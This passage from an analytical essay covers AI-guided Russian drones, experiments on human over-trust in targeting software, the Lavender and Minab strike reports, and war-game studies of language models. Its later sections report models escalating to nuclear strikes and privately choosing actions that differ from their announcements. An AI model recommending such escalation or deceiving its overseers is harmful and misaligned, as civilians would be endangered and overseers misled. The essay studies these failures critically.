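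International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence believes the V2U navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. It would then not need satellite navigation, which Ukraine also jams. The article also lists an Intel wireless adapter among the drone's parts. An ordinary adapter could load data before take-off but would be of little use for steering a drone many kilometres away, so it does not seriously weaken the case that the drone guides itself.

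A drone's observed behaviour is weaker evidence than its hardware, because someone on the ground who sees a drone turn towards a truck cannot tell whether the software chose the truck or an engineer loaded a picture of it beforehand. CSIS checked its findings against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts, and it followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, but its account of the missing control equipment still depends on Ukrainian technical work.

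CSIS also says that Russia has kept deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties, which affects how to judge its commanders' intent. An army can call the first drone strike on a civilian a mistake, but if it learns of the strike and keeps launching the same drone with the same software, it has accepted that more civilians will be hit.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that looks about as sophisticated as a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

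Kramer reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Ukrainian officers and drone experts said that once it was close, its software chose the exact point to hit, "most likely propane tanks". Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her statement is compatible with CSIS's remark about the V2U, because casualties include the injured and people may have died in undocumented attacks.

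The drones had no antennas for an operator's signals, and air-defence crews detected no radio traffic from the group of about six in which this one flew. This evidence rules out a pilot using radio, but it does not show that the software chose a target, because a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need such an antenna either.

Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars and can process video on board the drone. Bondar called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But the drone would need such a computer just to navigate by landmarks, and the investigators found stored terrain images for that purpose.

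The code distinguishes a drone that selects targets from one that only navigates. The computer's memory was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say it listed the types of object the drone's makers had trained it to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need such a list.

This decisive evidence comes only from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as lawless and in persuading Western governments to restrict chip sales. An outside laboratory should therefore examine a copy of the memory, although Ukraine's interest does not imply that its officials invented the evidence. Times reporters saw the remains of two other drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear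 in the article. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and accounts in other outlets repeat the Times's findings, so they add no independent confirmation.

The drone also never reached the tanks, so nobody saw it attack one. It may have recognised a tank and flown straight at it without allowing for the building in between. It may equally have hit the wall while still navigating, before it had selected a target. The evidence strongly suggests that its makers built it to select targets without supervision, but the claim that it did so on this flight is an inference.

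Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said of the attack that "machines are making decisions to strike", but Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool". Kushnikov's description fits the decisions that mattered most, because people chose the city, the petrol station and the kinds of object to attack. They left the software to decide which object at the station to hit and how to get there.

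Whether the Molniya was "fully autonomous" depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, which people had selected, and the tank was only the aim point, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous under the American directive. If it would have attacked any propane tank it recognised on the way, it was autonomous. To tell which, investigators would need to know whether the software searched for tanks throughout the flight or only within a set distance of the station.

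The people who launched the drone bear most of the blame on either reading. If the station served only civilians, the order to attack it was unlawful, however accurately the drone carried it out. Hitting the wall was a separate failure of navigation. A pilot with a working video link might have steered round the building and spared the three people who died there. But that pilot would still have had orders to blow up gas tanks at a petrol station in a city, which might have killed other people instead.

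Minaiev's crews have since had to defend against the drones' software as well as the drones themselves. Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and plastic sheets propped at odd angles around its propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheets may save a petrol station, but they could also put someone else at risk, because a drone that cannot find a tank may fly on until it finds something similar.

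### What would show that a drone overrode its commander

A drone overrides its commander if it attacks something that its instructions excluded, or if it receives an order to stop and carries on. A Molniya without a receiver cannot do the second, because no order can reach it. To show that it did the first, investigators would have to know what it had been told, what its software decided and whether the aircraft responded as the software directed. They would need:

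- **The mission file**, with the route, the search area, the permitted types of target and any forbidden zones.
- **The software's log**, with the time and place of each object it recognised, its confidence in each, and the one it selected.
- **The camera footage**, to check whether the object was really there and what stood in the way.
- **The wreckage of the same aircraft**, to rule out a jammed rudder or damage from gunfire, with a record of who had handled it since the crash.
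- **The commander's orders**, to compare with what the staff entered in the mission file.

Suppose the commander had ordered the drone to keep away from apartment buildings, and witnesses in the street saw it crash near one. They would have seen the same crash in each of three cases. If the mission file marked the buildings as forbidden and the log showed the software selecting a tank beside one, the drone would have gone beyond its instructions. If the staff had forgotten to enter the forbidden zone, the software would have followed incomplete instructions. If the log showed a command to turn right and the wreckage showed a broken rudder, the cause would be mechanical.

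For a drone that still has a radio link, the most important record would be proof that it received and decoded an order to stop. A log showing that the pilot sent the order would not be enough, because jamming could have blocked the signal.

Autonomous drones tend to leave fewer of these records than piloted ones. Small Wars Journal notes that a weapon with no data link may leave no operator's log or video after an attack, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Investigators were unusually lucky that the Molniya computers Ukraine has were unencrypted, and Russia could encrypt the next batch. Even a complete copy of the memory would not include the commander's orders, which are in Russia.

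## How well people supervise machine targeting

Other targeting systems stay linked to a person and wait for her approval before anyone fires. She protects civilians only if she notices when the software is wrong. Researchers have studied this by giving people deliberately bad advice and counting how often they follow it. These experiments help estimate the share of bad strikes that a supervisor approves, which is e in the off-switch calculation. Reports from Gaza and Iran describe supervision in real wars, but what happened there is much less certain.

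### Choosing which missile to redirect

The US Navy designed the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile so that an operator could redirect it in flight, for example towards an air-defence launcher that has just revealed its position by switching on its radar. One strike could involve 128 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to divert.

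The participants were 64 undergraduates from a systems engineering class, who had about 90 minutes of training and had to pass a quiz. Each student worked through two scenarios on paper, circling the missile to redirect on a grid of missiles and targets. In one scenario, the grid also had symbols ranking the three choices. For half of the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong one because they had received intelligence that the computer's formula did not include.

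The ranking made students much faster, whether or not it was correct. It did not make them significantly more accurate overall, and students with a wrong ranking gave more wrong answers than students with a correct one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2.4% of the time. Cummings and Guerlain caution that their test does not establish cause. The students with a wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, so their problem may have been harder.

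The result still changed the design. In the next prototype, the computer found every missile that had the right warhead and enough fuel to reach the new target, a search that would overwhelm a person. But it no longer ranked them, so the operator had to compare them herself. She might know things the formula would not account for, such as that another target was about to appear or that one missile's radio was failing.

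### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from a supposed teammate, which the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

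Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, the rate varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. The evidence is weak at the top of the scale because only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

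Changing an answer on the advice of a well-tested system was sensible for the average participant, who got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Participants who were good at the task relied on the AI less. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. Counting only the cases in which people follow wrong advice shows over-trust more clearly.

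### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) made that count with future army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same aircraft test. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

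When the AI was wrong, cadets changed their answers to match it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds, compared with 18.2% for the public. Both figures probably understate over-trust, because they seem to include rounds in which participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. During practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, cadets abandoned about 11% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public about 35%.

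The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for a less thoroughly tested one, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background and practice scores, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about West Point, such as how it selects its students, may therefore matter more than its AI classes. Timing may also matter, because the cadets took the test three years after the public did, and ChatGPT came out in between. The cadets were also answering a survey for a little course credit, so their results may not show how tired officers would act in a war.

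People can also trust a machine too little, rejecting its advice even when it deserves trust. Researchers call this tendency algorithm aversion. The experiment by Kahn and colleagues is useful evidence about over-trust but much weaker evidence about aversion. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all rounds with AI advice, which is hard to believe as a measure of distrust. The public completed 1,592 such rounds, and the advice was correct in about half of them, so the 718 recorded rejections would mean that people turned down about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

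### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants played drone operators. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemies or allies. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

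The researchers reminded participants that errors could kill children. The robot then told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but they did not know that its advice was random.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

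After the robot disagreed with them, people in the online group did worse than chance. Their accuracy fell about half as much over the whole experiment, because the robot agreed with them half the time, and they then almost always kept their answer.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine did so in a text box. This makes the result more relevant to officers, who get their recommendations from screens. People's confidence in their own answers seemed to matter more. In the laboratory, those who reversed their answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Participants were also somewhat less willing to change an answer from "ally" to "enemy" than the other way round.

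Asking a colleague when you are unsure is reasonable if the colleague is competent, but participants wrongly assumed that the robot was. Online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves, though nothing they had seen supported that, and they never learned which answers were right. Army image analysts usually get more feedback than this, but not always, because it can take months to establish who was inside a collapsed building.

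Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting, and they call for tests with soldiers and police officers.

### When people trust too much or too little

People deferred to the machine much more often in the drone experiment than in the aircraft test. One likely reason is that the drone operators had nothing left to check once the symbol disappeared, whereas participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the wings with a guide. The tasks and participants also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

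A good record can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-trusting automation when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can therefore weaken the human check while still reducing total mistakes. Suppose one program is wrong on 10% of its targets and an alert supervisor catches six in ten of those errors, so 4% get through. A better program is wrong on 2%, and its supervisor, who has hardly ever seen it fail, catches one error in ten, so 1.8% get through. The second supervisor catches errors on only 0.2% of targets, compared with 6% for the first.

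Time pressure is another possible cause. In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues found that people doing a missile-planning task used the automation significantly more often when they were short of time. But their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly, so they may have been using the software to work faster without giving up their own judgement.

Distrust seems to be stronger when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the participants the robot advised described following it blindly. But people who would reject a computer's judgment about whether killing is right may still believe its label of a building as a barracks, and the moral decision often depends on that label.

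The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner after misreading or overlooking data from Aegis, which had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. Kahn and colleagues wrongly give the shootdown as an example of under-trust, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. The officers said that a reviewer might spend about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

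If this is accurate, the supervision was nominal. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name reviews 180 names an hour, and about 18 of them are wrong. Checking that each target is a man would catch only the women listed by mistake.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also call the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required. They say this in a footnote that relies on a Washington Post article, so it does not settle the matter.

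Both accounts could be partly true. Commanders might have accepted a 10% error rate and then given reviewers very little to do. In that case, automation bias would be the wrong explanation, because the officers would have been following a policy rather than trusting a machine more than they had been told to. Logs of how long each review took and how many names reviewers rejected would largely settle whether the checks were real.

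### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence for strike planners. Kahn and colleagues report that when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven earlier, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

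A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person reviewing 1,000 targets in sequence, without rest, would have 86 seconds for each. But armies use teams. If n people are reviewing at any moment and each target needs k separate checks, such as identity, legality and risk to civilians, the average time for each check is

**1.44 × n / k minutes**

| Reviewers working at once | One check per target | Three checks per target |
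|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 48 minutes |

The number of strikes therefore doesn't show that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds. Planners can also review fixed targets weeks before a war begins. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* provides more direct evidence of haste, relaying a Bloomberg report on the preparations. People familiar with a Pentagon review told Bloomberg that staff had spent hours preparing proposed target lists in earlier conflicts, and that Maven helped cut much of this work to minutes. The software may have removed tedious searching, or people may have stopped checking things they used to check.

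Ukrainian officers may face a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues list Delta, GisArta and Kropyva as Ukrainian systems that combine battlefield sensor data and produce recommendations. More sensors produce more recommendations, and an army short of soldiers cannot keep adding reviewers. But Kahn and colleagues don't report how many recommendations an officer handles in a shift, so nobody can tell from their work whether Ukrainian reviewers are overwhelmed. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the American strike on a school in Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but this opinion doesn't measure anyone's workload.

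### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its findings. Most of what is publicly known about the findings comes from a Bloomberg report that cites more than two dozen current and former American officials.

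The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. By about 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound. Images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database.

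The New York Times had earlier reported that targeting officials used an image about seven years old that did not show the school. The image's age may not fully explain the mistake, since commercial images from 2018 already showed signs of a school.

Investigators reportedly found that heavy reliance on AI contributed to the strike on the Minab school. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for Maven's data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The Washington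 Post reported that Maven generated and prioritised targets during the campaign, but this does not show that it proposed the school as a target.

Officials also blamed several human decisions. The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest safer ways to attack, and no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site. A military can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers got the location of a Yugoslav arms agency wrong. The databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address.

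Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. This can be true even if people supervised the targeting at Minab in name only. An officer who opened the main file would have seen a military compound, and the note that might have changed her mind was in another system. Like the Patriot crews, she would have lacked independent information.

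A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House said the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". Whether the attack was lawful depends on what its planners knew and what they could have checked, and using software does not reduce their duty to check.

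### The warning that never came

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The officials' account of Minab describes an error of omission, since staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that the intelligence was sound.

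The experiments with missiles, aircraft and robots all tested errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure omissions, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice. Omissions may be harder to prevent, because nothing prompts an officer to reopen a file that looks complete, whereas an operator whose robot disagrees has a reason to think again.

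The advice in the drone and aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than an officer would expect from working equipment. If Lyell and Coiera are right about reliable automation, officers who rarely see a mistake may be less alert than the participants were. But officers also have experience, colleagues and more than ten seconds to decide. Because of these differences, the 8% and 67% figures from the experiments can't be applied to an army.

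The field reports involve real officers and real deaths, but they provide no error rate. Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets, and the public does not know how many others were wrong or how many mistakes reviewers caught beforehand. The experiments are good evidence that people over-trust machines even when free to disagree. The reports from Iran suggest that old data and staff cuts can cause supervision to fail however sceptical the approving officer is.

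### Making supervision effective

Giving supervisors independent evidence is the best-supported measure, although most of that support is indirect. People deferred less often when they could check the aircraft for themselves, and the Minab analyst's note might have stopped the strike if it had reached the planners. The evidence has to come from a different source, because three officers who read the same outdated entry provide little more protection than one. For a building, this could be a recent photograph that someone outside the targeting team has checked for signs of civilians.

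A more modest measure is to display information without recommending an action. Cummings and Guerlain chose this for the Tomahawk, citing an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate computer advice did better than pilots with none, but those with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended leaving out the advice unless it is perfectly reliable. That is a strict standard, and a system that is right 99% of the time might still save more people with good advice than it harms with bad advice. Leaving out the ranking also slowed the Tomahawk students.

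Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-trust in a program for planning healthy meals. Their own results give some reason to doubt this approach, because participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Requiring a written reason for each reversal might work better, but their experiments did not test that.

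There is weaker evidence for time floors, which set a minimum period for each review. Time pressure makes people use automation more, but none of these experiments tested a minimum. Three 30-minute checks on each of 1,000 targets in one day would take 1,500 hours of work, or 125 people on 12-hour shifts. An army that could not spare them would have to attack fewer targets that day. At Minab, a time floor would have helped only if the reviewer could have used the half hour to request a new image instead of looking at the same old one.

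After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. Software is good at detecting problems such as a seven-year-old photograph. But if officers again assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike, the tools could encourage the error they are meant to prevent. Each target's file should therefore list what the software checked and what it had no data on.

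*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that developers keep a consistent approach to design and clearly explain any departure from it to existing users. It warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

An army could measure its own supervision by planting fictitious targets in the queue, such as a clinic listed as a command post. It would remove each approved fake before a weapon could be assigned. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to baggage scans. The share of fictitious targets that reviewers approved would directly estimate e under officers' actual workload and with the data they actually have.

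The authority to refuse is the hardest measure to assess from experiments. Laboratory participants could reject any recommendation without consequences, whereas an officer may have to explain a refusal to a commander who has promised a thousand strikes by morning. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are at fault, not the operator's bias. Training the operator to be sceptical would then achieve little. She would need the power to delay a strike until someone answered her question, and her commander would need to give a written reason for overruling her.

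## AI models tested in war games and restricted tasks

Even an officer who is free to refuse a strike starts from what the software has proposed. In the systems described so far, that proposal came from software built for one job, such as classifying radar tracks or ranking missiles. Armies are now adding language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any subject. Nobody has specified what these models should recommend in a crisis, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what they do recommend.

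In a war game, a language model plays a government or advises one. The rules usually allow every listed option, including nuclear attack, so a model that launches one doesn't break them. The game tests whether the model stays within limits that most people would take for granted. In a restricted task, people tell an AI agent which systems it may access, and anything it does on other systems is unauthorised.

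### Eight countries for fourteen days

Early work on language models as military planners was only qualitative. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) took a quantitative approach. Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each copy wrote down its private reasoning and then chose up to three actions, plus any messages, from a list of 27 options that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences, which all eight copies read the next day. The prompt stated that the models' actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

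The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 points for de-escalation to 4 for posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. All of them built up their armed forces, although they could have chosen to disarm. In one game, GPT-3.5 played a country called Red. When its rival, Purple, acquired nuclear weapons, Red launched a full nuclear attack to remove the threat.

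These are the results from the calmest scenario, in which no country had attacked another before the game began:

| Model | Nuclear share of all actions | Average nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 20.4 |

Nuclear strikes made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, which averages more than one strike per game because the eight countries took nearly 600 actions in each. As with Patriot's two wrongful shots, how alarming the result looks depends heavily on the denominator.

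GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training in which people reward a model for helpful and harmless answers. It once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." The difference between its behaviour and that of the finished GPT-4 is good evidence that training can instil restraint. All five models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues offered their results as a proof of concept rather than a measure of risk.

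### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Two years later, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set newer models against one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

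In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of a game in which it had been warned of an imminent enemy strike. The other two resulted from a rule that gave every nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of battlefield strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. In some footnotes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, which contradicts his main text.

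The 95% figure is also an upper limit on the share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon. It includes every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of the higher steps are only threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a last warning. Three times in the tournament, a side made threats of this kind before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Accidental escalations seem to count too.

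Eight of the 30 options were concessions, even if only symbolic, and no model ever chose one. The most conciliatory option the models did choose was to send all forces back to their starting positions, which they did 45 times in about 650 decisions. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

The scoring helps explain this behavior. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession while its opponent attacked would lose territory. If only one side launched an all-out attack, it could win before the other had a turn to retaliate, whereas real nuclear powers have to expect retaliation. The score did not count the people killed. Like the readiness score that left a hospital without supplies, it omitted most of the reasons for restraint. The models saw the result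 of every turn, so they could learn which moves gained territory.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. According to the prompt for the scenario that Gemini took to all-out war, hesitation meant annihilation and "success requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that launched in that scenario was following its briefing. The briefings also described one country's leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and Gemini repeated this description almost word for word in its reasoning when it played that leader.

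Payne responds to the criticism that the models were primed by noting that all three received the same briefings and played both countries, yet behaved very differently. This is a good argument that priming did not cause the differences between models, but it does not explain why all three escalated so far. A briefing that pushed every model toward escalation would leave those differences intact.

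His most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it reached the tactical nuclear level 17% of the time and never beat another model. In games with a fixed last turn, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. The deadline games also had more frightening scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. But one was a race for mineral rights with no threat to national survival, and GPT-5.2 still escalated further in it than in nearly all its open-ended games. An army that tested such a model only without deadlines could easily have judged it safe.

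### Single decisions

A long game makes it hard to tell what caused a particular choice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on one decision at a time. It was produced by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on language-model decision systems for the US government. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios. Half were about how far to escalate in a crisis, and in these the model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Eight models answered each version of each question five times, with the options reshuffled, which produced about 380,000 answers.

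Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to the escalation questions, and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. On average across the models, they chose nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and advice that ignored them would be poor.

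The models were also inconsistent. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The scenarios clearly influenced the answers, because a model that picked a nuclear option at random 15% of the time would give both kinds of answer on about 56% of questions. Still, an officer who asked the same question twice could get a nuclear threat the first time and a conventional one the second. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

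Multiple-choice questions leave out some of the answers a model would otherwise give. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined or qualified the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

It may seem impossible that nuclear use appears in under 2% of answers here and in up to 95% of Payne's games. Part of the difference is in the counting. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

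**1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%**

A small risk per decision becomes a large risk per crisis. The remaining gap must come from the models, the briefings and the rules.

### One model in three tests

The prompt can affect a model's decision more than the strategic situation does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the final move in a board game between two countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Launching always won, retaliation was impossible, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. He presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

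In one version, the nuclear power was already winning and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. When Touchent told it to write all its analysis in English, an instruction with no bearing on strategy, the rate rose to 93%. The rate was 37% when the same English prompt included an instruction to reason in Japanese. But no language was reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched 53% of the time in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in both French and Portuguese.

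GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis of up to 40 turns | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 64% of its games, never chose all-out war |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a board game that launching always wins | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a written crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

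Read alone, the second row makes the model look reckless, and the third makes it look cautious. The three teams also used different settings, and Touchent had GPT-5.2 reason only briefly. Each percentage describes GPT-5.2 with a particular prompt, list of options and way of winning, rather than a fixed property of the model.

The board game had no real stakes, and its rules gave the models no reason to hold back. The high launch rates may mainly show that most of the models treated it as only a game, and aggressive play in a game doesn't indicate a tendency to kill. This explanation is weaker for the models that Rivera and colleagues told their actions were real, although those models may not have treated the scenario as real either.

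### How people play

Neither people nor models face real consequences in a war game, so the fairest comparison is between the two in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with language models that simulated those teams. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and the models' responses shifted when the scenario changed. Payne describes the models as "significantly more aggressive", which is stronger than the paper's wording.

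The models also failed to simulate different kinds of people. The researchers gave the imaginary players different characters, including "pacifist" and "aggressive sociopath", but the models' decisions did not change significantly. An army that used these models as stand-in staff or enemies in exercises would therefore see similar decisions whichever characters it assigned.

This game had no nuclear options, and the models are now more than two years old. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play under the same conditions. Given the same briefings and reward for escalating, experts in Payne's game might have launched too. Rivera and colleagues note that people tend to be more cautious in similar games, but the conditions in those games were not identical. Arkin's case for ethical robots also lacks a comparison between soldiers and machines facing the same decision.

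### Whether the models only imitate fiction

Sceptics say that these models are imitating thrillers and Cold War strategy books, and there is some evidence for this. Rivera and colleagues suggest that their models escalated partly because scholars of international relations write much more about escalation than de-escalation, though they did not test the idea. Payne observes that the models' training data probably included strategists who treated small nuclear weapons as usable. The effect of Japanese is also consistent with this explanation, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs, though he could not inspect the training data to confirm the source.

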